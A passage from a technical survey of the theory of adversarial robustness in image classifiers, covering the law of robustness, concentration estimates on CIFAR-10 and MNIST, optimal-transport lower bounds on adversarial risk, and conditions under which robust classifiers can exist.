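For ImageNet, they predicted that a robust model needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small. The prediction rests on two uncertain inputs:

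- They took n to be 14 million, the size of the full ImageNet collection. The standard training set of 1.28 million images lowers the prediction about tenfold.
- They assumed an effective dimension of roughly 2,000, though they also cite a published estimate of about 40. With 40, even 14 million images would require only 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached.

Bubeck and Sellke gave a reason the published estimates might be too low. Data confined to a small region of radius r are more concentrated, and behave as if their dimension were d/r². But they did not estimate r for ImageNet.

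Later networks have not settled the matter. The certified accuracy of Lipschitz-constrained networks has risen gradually with size, with no jump like the one on MNIST. For the 300 million generated images behind the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, nd is 9 × 10¹¹, hundreds of times the size of even the largest Lipschitz-constrained networks. The record network is also far smaller than nd, but its success does not contradict the law, which applies only to models that fit their training labels below the noise level. The law does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped adversarial training.

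### How much smoothness the usual budgets need

A model size of nd allows a Lipschitz constant of order 1 on data of length 1, which is much smoother than necessary for robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. If a function outputs +1 or −1 on every training image and has a Lipschitz constant of 2 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, its sign cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of any of these images.

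Putting this constant on the law's scale means shrinking the unit cube until its longest diagonal is 1. This divides all distances by √3,072, or about 55, so the constant rises from 2 to 111. The required size is then nd/111², or about 12,500 parameters, which is less than one per training image. So for images spread evenly over the cube, the law requires no more parameters at this budget than ordinary fitting does. It could require more if real images form tight clusters, because such clusters have a higher effective dimension.

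### Steep somewhere, or close to errors everywhere?

A model larger than the law's minimum size can still be sensitive to small changes in its input. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Random-features models, which train only the last layer, stay sensitive at every size. Models that approximate a wide network by a linear function of its weights can be about as robust as the law allows once p reaches nd, if they use suitable activations.

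A model below the minimum size must have a large Lipschitz constant, but this constant measures only its steepest slope. For example, a function could be smooth and accurate except for a very narrow spike around each mislabelled training image. Its Lipschitz constant would be huge, but a new image would almost never fall near a spike. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels perfectly while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore does not show that typical images have errors nearby, even for very small models.

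### Weaker assumptions about the data

Peter reports that Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption in 2023. For any data in a bounded region, they proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order ε√(n/p). This bound lacks the original law's factor of √d, so a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires only about n parameters. That is hardly more than fitting requires anyway, since they also showed that any model needs about nε² parameters to get below the noise level, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

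They also proved a bound of order ε × n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model cannot overcome it. The bound arises because n points in a bounded d-dimensional region cannot all be far apart, and neighbouring points may have different labels. The effect is tiny in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and even with an effective dimension of 15 it is only 2.1.

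Peter extended the factor √d to a wide class of distributions that the original theorem excludes. Isoperimetry in Bubeck and Sellke's sense requires Gaussian-type tails, meaning that the probability of a deviation t falls like e^(−t²). Many log-concave distributions, whose log-density is concave, have heavier tails that fall only like e^(−t). An example is the distribution whose coordinates are independent Laplace variables, each with density proportional to e^(−|x|). For such data, Peter proved the law at the same rate and with the same constant, as long as Q is at most 61n.

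The condition matters because a model with nd parameters far exceeds its limit when d is large. For larger models, Peter's bound is weaker than the original by a factor of order √(n/Q), so the size it requires for a Lipschitz constant of order 1 falls from about nd to about n√d. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 million parameters instead of 150 million. Peter constructed an example in which the original rate fails, but it requires Q to exceed 2²⁸n. It is not known whether the original rate holds when Q is between 61n and 2²⁸n.

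For general log-concave data, the bound also loses a factor of √(log d), which comes from the best published estimate for the KLS conjecture on how well log-concave distributions satisfy isoperimetry. Bizeul and colleagues announced a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. If the proof is correct, the factor disappears.

### Errors under attack on new data

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust generalization, meaning performance under attack on new inputs, a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied it for arbitrary bounded data. Let f have Lipschitz constant L and a training error of σ² − ε, and let an attacker move each input by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm. The attack changes each output by at most Lρ, so

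training error under attack ≤ (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²

On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. With σ² = 0.36, a training error of 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data but at least 0.36 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is.

More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on L that again grows like n^(1/d). A finer version applies only to functions with a small error under attack and also depends on ρ. Without isoperimetry, neither bound depends on the number of parameters, so neither can be used to judge whether a larger model would help. The finer bound also requires ε to exceed a multiple of n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so the finer bound is of no use unless the effective dimension is small. Both bounds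 cover only the squared loss.

### Classifiers instead of smooth outputs

The original law applies to squared loss, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. In 2025, Das, Batra and Srivastava extended the law to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that, according to More and colleagues, includes the common ones for classification. The extension still measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant of the model's output. *The Price of Robustness* points out that this is a poor measure for a classifier, because rescaling all its scores changes the constant without changing the predicted labels.

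*The Price of Robustness* replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. It considers a finite family of N classifiers, the best of which has a true error rate of R. If a member's training error is at most R − ε, its average distance is, up to constants, at most the larger of

(1/ε) × √(log N/(nd)) and √(log(1/ε)/d)

Here log N replaces p, so the average distance can be of order 1 only if log N is about nd. Using an average over inputs also removes the objection about narrow spikes, because a few steep places hardly affect the average. But the bound never falls below about 1/√d. For CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 1, this minimum corresponds to a distance of about 1, which is more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The theorem therefore cannot show that a small network fails at that budget.

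The result no longer needs continuous outputs, but it does need a finite family, such as networks that store their weights with limited precision. With continuous parameters, a tiny change can flip every label at once. For example, a classifier that returns the sign of w × tanh(x) reverses all its labels when w changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. To cover infinite families, the paper returns to smooth scores and bounds the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

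The paper also reports experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of 128 to 2,048 units per layer trained to at least 99% accuracy on the training data. The average distance to an adversarial example grew with width and then levelled off. Networks built from step functions, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, followed the same trend on MNIST. The distances were measured with attacks, so the true distances may be shorter. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about half the test images correctly. The trend is consistent with the law, but the experiments do not test whether anything special happens near nd parameters.

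### Two-layer networks with any weights

A network with one hidden layer of m units has about m × d parameters, so the law becomes L ≥ √(n/m). Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured this bound, with no limit on the size of the weights, before the general theorem was proved. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and all other piecewise-linear units.

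Shmalo approximates the functions that networks compute rather than their parameters, because no finite grid of parameter settings can approximate every network when the weights are unlimited. Each ReLU unit bends the network's output along one flat boundary. Bends along different boundaries cannot cancel each other except where the boundaries cross, so the slope of the output jumps at each bend. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can jump by at most 2L. This limits the strength of every bend, however large the original weights were, so a finite grid of bounded bends can approximate the functions.

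The theorem places no limit on the size of the weights, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer of piecewise-linear units, and only data that are Gaussian, uniform on a sphere or similarly concentrated. The argument fails for smooth units because two of them can have very large weights that almost cancel. With three layers, Bubeck and Sellke's counterexample applies.

Shmalo also constructed a ReLU network with 2n hidden units that fits any n labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another, as random inputs in high dimensions are. The network has about 2n × d parameters, so the law is accurate here up to constant and logarithmic factors.

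### A trade-off that more data cannot remove

The law of robustness comes from noise in a finite training set. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derived a limit that remains even with unlimited data. Let R(f) be the average loss of f on new inputs, taken as half the squared error, and let R_ρ(f) be the average loss when an attacker may change each input x to any x′ within a budget of ρ. If f predicts the label y well at both x and x′, then f(x) and f(x′) must be close to each other. Bahmani turns this into the inequality

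R(f) + R_ρ(f) ≥ (1/6) × average over x of the largest (f(x′) − f(x))²

So if every accurate predictor in a family changes sharply around typical inputs, none of them is robust.

Bahmani then derives a condition on the data from a quantity that resembles the Poincaré constant. A distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality if the variance of every function is at most a constant times its average squared slope. Bahmani replaces the slope with the change that an attacker can cause. For each f in the family, divide the variance of f(x) by the average of the largest (f(x′) − f(x))², and let C be three times the largest such ratio. Then

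C × R_ρ(f) + (C + 1) × R(f) ≥ Var(y)/6

(The paper prints the first term without the factor C, but its proof supports only the version with C.) To predict well, f must vary about as much as the labels do. If C is small, no function in the family can vary that much without changing sharply within the budget, so at least one of the two losses must be large. A larger budget makes C smaller.

In linear regression, we can calculate how large an attack must be before accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of d independent inputs with variance 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ, and let θ be the vector of weights. An ℓ2 change of length ρ to the inputs can move the prediction by ρ‖θ‖. Once ρ is well above σ/‖θ‖, the attack adds more error than the noise, and no accurate linear predictor is robust. With an ℓ∞ budget, the threshold falls to σ/(√d‖θ‖) if all d weights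 have equal size, but stays at σ/‖θ‖ if only one weight is nonzero.

Bubeck and Sellke had noted that a Poincaré inequality gives no useful lower bound on the average slope in their setting, because a function made of narrow spikes can fit the training labels with almost no variance. Bahmani avoids this problem by requiring accuracy on new inputs, where the spikes do not help. The number of parameters does not appear in Bahmani's inequality. Enlarging the family can raise C but never lower it, so a bigger network may avoid a trade-off that a smaller one faces, though the theorem does not give the size at which this happens.

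## Measuring the concentration of real image data

The limits on all classifiers apply to real images only to the extent that they are concentrated. Researchers can try to estimate the concentration function h(α, ε) from samples, such as the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. This function gives the lowest adversarial risk possible for a classifier with an error rate of at least α.

### Why the search has to use simple sets

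The task is to find a set that holds at least a share α of the images and whose ε-expansion holds as few as possible. When only samples are available, replacing each probability with a share of the sample fails if every set is allowed. Suppose there are 50,000 images and α is 5%. A set could consist of 2,500 of the images themselves, chosen so that no other image in the sample lies within ε of any of them. The set and its expansion would then each hold 5% of the sample, but the set's true probability would be about zero because new images would almost never coincide with those 2,500 points.

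Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched only among sets with simple shapes. If a family of sets is simple enough, the share of the sample that falls in each set is close to that set's true probability, for all the sets at once. The expansions must be simple too, because the method also measures their shares. This rules out the error regions of neural networks, since nobody has a suitable bound on how complex their expansions can be. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such regions, the results on the training images did not hold for new images.

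Prescott and colleagues split the total error of such an estimate into three parts:

- modelling error, because the slowest-growing set may not belong to the chosen family;
- sampling error, because shares of a sample differ from true probabilities;
- optimisation error, because the search may miss the best set in the family.

Modelling and optimisation errors can only make the estimate of h too high, while sampling error can make it too high or too low. A richer family of sets reduces the modelling error but usually increases the sampling error and makes the search harder. Researchers can check the sampling error by measuring the chosen set again on images that the search did not use.

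### Rectangles and balls

For ℓ∞ changes, Mahloujifar and colleagues enclosed dense clusters of images in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. An image deep inside a box is safe, because a small change cannot move it out. Their search has three steps:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the share q with the shortest distances.
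2. Sort these images into T clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and enclose each cluster in a box.
3. Adjust q to get the smallest expansion for which the region outside the boxes still holds at least a share α of the images.

They proved that the best sets of this kind approach the true concentration as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together. The proof does not cover the search for those sets, because k-means does not always find the best clusters.

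On CIFAR-10, a search using 40 boxes found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images. Expanding the region by the perturbation budget of 8/255 raised its share to 18.1%. The expanded region contained only 13.7% of the training images, so the sampling error was considerable, and using more boxes increased it.

They then compared the estimates with results for the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.7% on unaltered images, so they searched for regions at least that large. The best region they found grew from 14.2% to 29.2%, while attacks caused errors on 53.0% of images. Concentration therefore could not explain the network's vulnerability. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the best region grew to 8.3%, and attacks caused errors on 10.7% of images. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the MNIST network was close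 to the best possible, but a better search later showed that it was not.

For ℓ2 changes, the search builds the error region from balls centred on training images, at each step adding the ball that increases the region's expansion least. On MNIST, at a budget of 1.58, it found a region that grows from 1.1% to 2.2%. The half-space method of Gilmer and colleagues gave a region of similar size that grows to 3.9%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.49, the best region grew only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

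### The Gaussian inequality in other norms

To find a better family of sets, Prescott and colleagues asked which sets grow slowest under ℓ∞ changes when the data are Gaussian. They extended the Gaussian inequality to every Gaussian distribution and every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2. The ℓp norm of a change δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), which approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows.

A Gaussian image can be written as x = θ + Sz, where θ is the mean, z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers and S is a matrix that describes how the pixel values vary together. (S is the square root of the covariance matrix.) Let ‖S‖ₚ be the largest factor by which S can stretch a vector, measured in the ℓp norm. If a set E has probability α, then

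P(E_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖S‖ₚ )

The bound follows from the standard inequality for z. Moving z by an ℓ2 distance r moves x by an ℓp distance of at most ‖S‖ₚ × r, because the ℓp length of a vector never exceeds its ℓ2 length when p is at least 2. So if z is within ℓ2 distance ε/‖S‖ₚ of a point that produces an image in E, then x is in E_ε.

A small change to this argument gives an exact answer for the ℓ∞ norm. Moving z by r changes pixel value i by at most σᵢ × r, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that value. The largest σᵢ can therefore replace ‖S‖ₚ in the formula. A half-space that depends only on the most variable pixel value grows at exactly this rate, so no set of the same probability grows more slowly.

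How much a half-space grows under attack depends heavily on its direction. Suppose images have 784 independent pixel values, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can change each value by up to 1. A half-space that holds 5% of the images grows to 26% if it depends on one pixel. It grows to nearly 100% if it depends on average brightness, because the attacker can shift the average by 1 and the average's standard deviation is only 1/28.

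The usual perturbation budgets are small compared with the spread of a single pixel's values. If CIFAR-10 images were Gaussian and the most variable pixel value had a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 would be an eighth of a standard deviation. Expanding a region containing 5.2% of the images by that amount could then increase its share to as little as 6.7%.

### A search over half-spaces

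These results led Prescott and colleagues to search among half-spaces. A half-space consists of all images x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values and b is a number. The ℓ∞ distance from any other image to the half-space is

(w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The expansion of a half-space is another half-space, so its share of the sample is easy to compute. The best weights w have a small sum of absolute values but make w·x vary widely across the images. Prescott and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the images vary most. They then raised the entries of each direction to various powers, since higher powers concentrate the weight on fewer pixels. For each candidate, they chose b so that the half-space held a share α of the images, and they kept the candidate with the smallest expansion.

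The search was first tested on 30,000 draws from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, for which the right answer is known. With α = 50% and a budget of 1, the true minimum after expansion is 84.13%, and the search found a half-space that expanded to 84.18%. Every region the box method found expanded to include all the draws. With α = 5%, the true minimum is 25.95%, and the half-space search found 26.4%, compared with 89.8% for the box method.

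The next table compares the two methods on real images. Each entry gives a region's share of the test images before and after expansion.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
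| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the region found by the half-space search grows by about one percentage point, while the region outside the boxes grows by twelve. The MNIST result also overturns the earlier interpretation of Mądry and colleagues' network, because the network's adversarial risk of 10.7% is about six times the 1.75% that a region of similar size reaches.

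The theory of half-spaces guarantees a sampling error below δ only with on the order of n log n/δ² samples. For CIFAR-10 and an error of one percentage point, this is about 250 million images, ignoring constants. The results are still credible because Prescott and colleagues measured each region on the half of the dataset that the search had not used. With 30,000 such images, the standard error of the 6.28% figure is only about 0.14 percentage points.

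### What a slow-growing region proves

The concentration function is a minimum over all sets of at least a given measure, so any such set gives an upper bound on it. If a region with measure of at least 5% grows to only 6.3% when expanded, then concentration alone does not rule out a robust accuracy of 93.7% for a classifier with a 5% error rate. The box method had shown this only for a robust accuracy of 81.9%.

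The search cannot prove an upper limit on robustness, because a set it never tried might grow even less. It can show that a slow-growing set exists, but if it finds none, the search may just have been poor, in the same way that a failed attack may just have been weak.

The value of h(5%, ε) is at least 5%, because an expansion always contains the original set. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the true value therefore lies between 5% and about 6.3%, so these images are barely concentrated under ℓ∞ changes of that size. By comparison, the network with the record accuracy under attack fails on 26% of images at the same ε.

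The result does not show how to train a better network. The classifier that corresponds to the half-space labels every image outside it correctly and every image inside it incorrectly. Building it would require knowing the true label of every possible image, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. The search also ignores labels, so it can return a region that no trained classifier would get wrong.

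### Images that two classes can reach

Another way to find limits from samples does use the labels. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts with pairs of images from different classes. If a photograph of a cat lies within 2ε of a photograph of a horse, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either photograph into that picture. A classifier can give the picture only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two photographs.

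For k images from each of two classes, the lowest possible adversarial risk takes three steps to compute:

1. Link every pair of images from different classes that are at most 2ε apart.
2. Find the largest number M of linked pairs in which no image appears twice.
3. Divide M by 2k.

If each class has 2,000 images and M is 400, every classifier fails on at least 400 of the 4,000 images, or 10%. A classical theorem on matchings shows that some classifier fails on exactly 10%. The lowest risk can also be found by solving an optimal transport problem in which moving an image by up to 2ε has cost 0 and moving it further has cost 1. If C is the lowest average cost of moving one class onto the other, the lowest risk is (1 − C)/2. In the example, C is 0.8, which again gives a risk of 10%.

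The bound uses the corrupted-instance definition of risk and can be positive even when a perfect classifier exists for unaltered images. A concentration bound, in contrast, requires an error region that it can expand.

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two equally common Gaussian classes for any norm. If the pixel values are independent with equal spread, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can move both class means towards their midpoint by up to ε in each pixel. This erases the difference between the means in every pixel where they are within ε of the midpoint. In the earlier example of 3,072 pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25 and means 0.05 from the midpoint, the best classifier has a risk of 0.002% at a budget of 8/255. At a budget of 0.05, the classes become indistinguishable and the risk rises to 50%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*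 (2020) combines transport with the high-dimensional geometry of each class to get explicit bounds for other distributions.

The method often gives a bound of zero on real images. Bhagoji and colleagues compared classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, using 2,000 training images per class. On CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and horses, the ℓ∞ bound is zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST, the bound is zero until the budget reaches 0.5, where no two images are distinguishable.

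The ℓ2 bounds become positive at large budgets, and adversarially trained networks did worse than the best performance the bounds allow. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training failed completely at budgets above 1.5, although making the two classes indistinguishable requires a much larger budget.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to turn three or more images into the same picture. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, call a group of images from different classes a conflict if a single picture is within ε of all of them. Let qᵥ be the probability that a classifier, which may choose labels at random, gets image v right under the worst attack. In any conflict, these probabilities add up to at most 1, because the classifier must divide its probability among the labels for the shared picture.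 The highest possible robust accuracy is the largest average of qᵥ that satisfies this rule for every conflict. Finding it is a linear programming problem.

Suppose there are three images, each from a different class. If each pair conflicts but no picture is within reach of all three, a classifier that chooses randomly can get each image right half the time, for a robust accuracy of 50%. A classifier without randomness can protect only one of the three, or 33%. If a single picture is within reach of all three, randomness no longer helps, and 33% is the best possible.

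*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) approaches the same problem using optimal transport. The attacker moves several classes at once to make them overlap as much as possible, and the amount of overlap determines the lowest risk a classifier can achieve.

The number of possible conflicts grows very quickly with the number of classes. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, at an ℓ2 budget of 4, Dai and colleagues computed the bound from pairs alone in about three minutes, but needed nearly three hours to include groups of three and more than a day to include groups of four. The bound remains valid without the larger groups, because leaving them out removes restrictions on the classifier and so can only lower the bound. Omitting them also makes little difference at moderate budgets. In the three-class problems, groups of three changed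 the result only once the lowest possible risk exceeded about 40%.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, found the same pattern with ten classes of 100 images each, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. They also adapted the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate method for transport problems, which handled budgets at which the exact linear program took too long. Its answers were slightly lower than the exact ones, so they are still valid lower bounds.

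All of these bounds are on the error rate, but networks are usually trained on the cross-entropy. A lower bound on the error rate is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy, because −log q is never less than 1 − q, but it is lower than it could be. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the exact minimum of the cross-entropy. For a fixed budget, the calculation uses the same rule about conflicts but minimises the average of −log qᵥ. For two equally common images that conflict, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

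### What a bound of zero means

Dai and colleagues computed the lowest possible risk for three MNIST classes, the digits 1, 4 and 7, under ℓ2 changes:

| ℓ2 budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% |

The full training set has about six times as many images per class as the smaller sample and gives a higher risk at every budget. In general, the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on it as the best classifier for the whole distribution. The risk measured on a sample is therefore too low on average, and a larger sample brings it closer to the true minimum.

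A slow-growing region shows that concentration does not force a high risk, while a positive transport bound is evidence that some risk is unavoidable. However, a transport bound of zero does not show that a robust classifier exists for new images.

The bound is zero at the usual budgets because the sampled images are so far apart. Dai and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in another class. On CIFAR-10, two images conflict at a budget of 0.5 only if they are at most 1 apart, but the class averages range from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. On MNIST, the averages range from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0.

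A classifier can reach zero risk on widely separated training images by memorising them and giving every picture within ε of a training image that image's label. This is little evidence of how well it will classify a new photograph that is more than ε from every training image.

The bounds are more informative about training, because they show what a network could achieve on its training images. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train networks on CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget for which the lowest possible risk is near zero, the networks still failed under attack on about 60% of their training images, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks did better only at the smallest budget tested, 1. The failure is therefore not due to overlap between the classes in the training data or to the difficulty of generalizing to new images.

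## Why the limits do not settle the case for real images

The theorems that limit the robustness of all classifiers assume that the data has particular properties, which photographs may lack. The concentration estimates for CIFAR-10 leave room for far more robustness than any network has shown. This gap may exist because the searches used to make the estimates allowed error regions that no real classifier would have. A more basic objection is that some of the theorems don't apply to photographs at all, because photographs occupy too little of the space of possible images.

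### Errors in an unlikely place

The concentration function depends only on the images. Shuffling all the labels in a dataset would leave it unchanged, although no classifier could then learn the task. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) gave an example with two equally common Gaussian classes that have the same spread in every direction. An input's true label depends on which side it lies of the flat boundary midway between the two centres. They proved that the slowest-growing region under ℓ2 changes is a half-space whose edge is parallel to this boundary. If the region is small, it lies on the side of one class farthest from the boundary.

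Suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1 and its centre is 3 units from the boundary. The slowest-growing region that holds 1% of the inputs then begins 5.05 units from the boundary, well beyond the centre of its class. No sensible training method would produce a classifier with this error region, because it would have to be right about every input near the boundary and wrong only about the inputs that least resemble the other class.

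The region's unlikely position does not necessarily change the numbers much. Expanding this region by 1 raises its probability from 1% to 7.3%. A more plausible classifier might place its boundary 0.95 too far into one class, so that its errors form a strip beside the true boundary. This strip also holds 1% of the inputs, and expanding it by 1 raises its probability to 8.4%. The example proves that a search can return an unrealistic region, but measuring how far this distorts the estimates for photographs requires data.

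### Images that people label differently

To find more realistic error regions, Zhang and Evans used disagreement between people. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (share who choose the most popular other label)

If 90% of people call a picture a cat, 10% call it a dog, and the dataset's label is "cat", the label uncertainty is 0.2. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label. A region's label uncertainty is the average over its images.

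The CIFAR-10H dataset contains labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% are above 0.7. Zhang and Evans found that the images misclassified by leading RobustBench networks had an average label uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all test images. The average for misclassified images also rose as networks became more accurate, so the remaining errors tend to be on images that people find ambiguous.

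They then adapted Mahloujifar and colleagues' search to look for slow-growing regions, built from balls or boxes, with a label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They searched on half the test images and measured the results on the other half. The table gives the highest robust accuracy these regions would allow at a target error rate of 5%.

| Norm and budget | Any region | Label uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
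|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The label requirement makes little difference here at the usual budgets, but it matters more at a higher error rate. For classifiers that err on 8% of unaltered images, it lowered the estimate at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%, while the best such network at the time scored 66% under attack. If these figures are taken at face value, label uncertainty accounts for 8 of the 24 points between the old estimate and that network's score.

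A search of this kind cannot prove an upper limit, so Zhang and Evans go too far when they describe 82% as the most one can hope for at that error rate. The estimate also applies only to classifiers whose errors are, on average, at least as ambiguous as those of current networks.

An image's label uncertainty helps predict whether a network will fail on it under attack. When Zhang and Evans let one network decline to label the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty, its accuracy under attack on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The maximum possible was 60.7%, so the network would have misclassified roughly 85% of the declined images under attack. Few datasets have enough human labels to measure label uncertainty, and a substitute based on a trained network's own predictions matched human disagreement poorly.

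### When a robust classifier can exist

Impossibility theorems seem to conflict with human vision, which copes well with small changes, and with the robustness certificates obtained for real networks. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) resolved the conflict by considering how much volume the images of a class occupy. It proved that robustness requires localization, which means that nearly all of a class's probability lies in an exponentially small volume.

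The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the attacker can move each one by an ℓ2 distance of ε. Suppose a classifier has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ.

1. At least one class must have a robust accuracy of 1 − δ or more.
2. The safe images of that class lie at least ε inside the region to which the classifier gives the class's label. Let C be the volume of that region.
3. Peeling a layer of thickness ε off the region leaves a volume of at most C × (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than C × e^(−nε). This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which also implies the classical isoperimetric inequality.

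So at least 1 − δ of the class lies in the region that remains after the peeling. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that region has at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the original volume. If there are K equally common classes, every one of them must be localized in this way, but up to Kδ of each class may lie outside its small region.

Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. The second theorem of Pal and colleagues therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a region that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of its images lie within 2ε of any other class's region. Then some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ. It assigns each class's label to all points within ε of that class's region, with adjustments where these expanded regions overlap. If δ = 1%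 and γ = 2%, its robust accuracy is at least 97%.

One of Pal and colleagues' examples uses the unit sphere, where concentration of measure is strong. Points in the first class lie at a distance from a point P that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of this class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. Pal and colleagues placed the classifier's boundary at 0.1, but moving it out to 0.8 makes almost every input safe against changes of up to 0.6. The sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' limit does not apply to the first class, because its density is unbounded near P.

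Neither theorem shows how to learn the classifier from examples. Pal and colleagues built a classifier for the special case in which each class lies near a flat, low-dimensional subspace. It reconstructs a new image from a few training images and chooses the majority label among them. It certifies polyhedra, which can extend much further in some directions than the ball that randomized smoothing certifies around an image. On MNIST images scaled to length 1, attacks inside these polyhedra drove a smoothed classifier's accuracy below chance at a budget of about 0.4, while the new classifier kept its accuracy. This comparison favours the new classifier because the attacks stayed within its certified regions.

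### The distance between classes

If two classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists whatever volume they occupy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves this with a function that is also reasonably smooth. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) considers two classes, positive and negative, whose closest members are at least 2r apart. One function that works is

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / (2r)

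The function f is at least 1 on every positive image and at most −1 on every negative image. Moving an image changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Its sign therefore cannot change within distance r of any of these images, and a classifier that returns the sign is both accurate and robust.

Image datasets appear to meet this condition easily. In Bhagoji and colleagues' sample of CIFAR-10 cats and horses, no cat was within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 of any horse, which gives r = 0.2, far above the usual perturbation budget.

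However, the theorem requires a gap between all possible cats and all possible horses, and a single picture that could belong to either class would eliminate it. Computing f also requires the distance to every possible cat, which no set of training images can provide.

### Photographs at rising resolution

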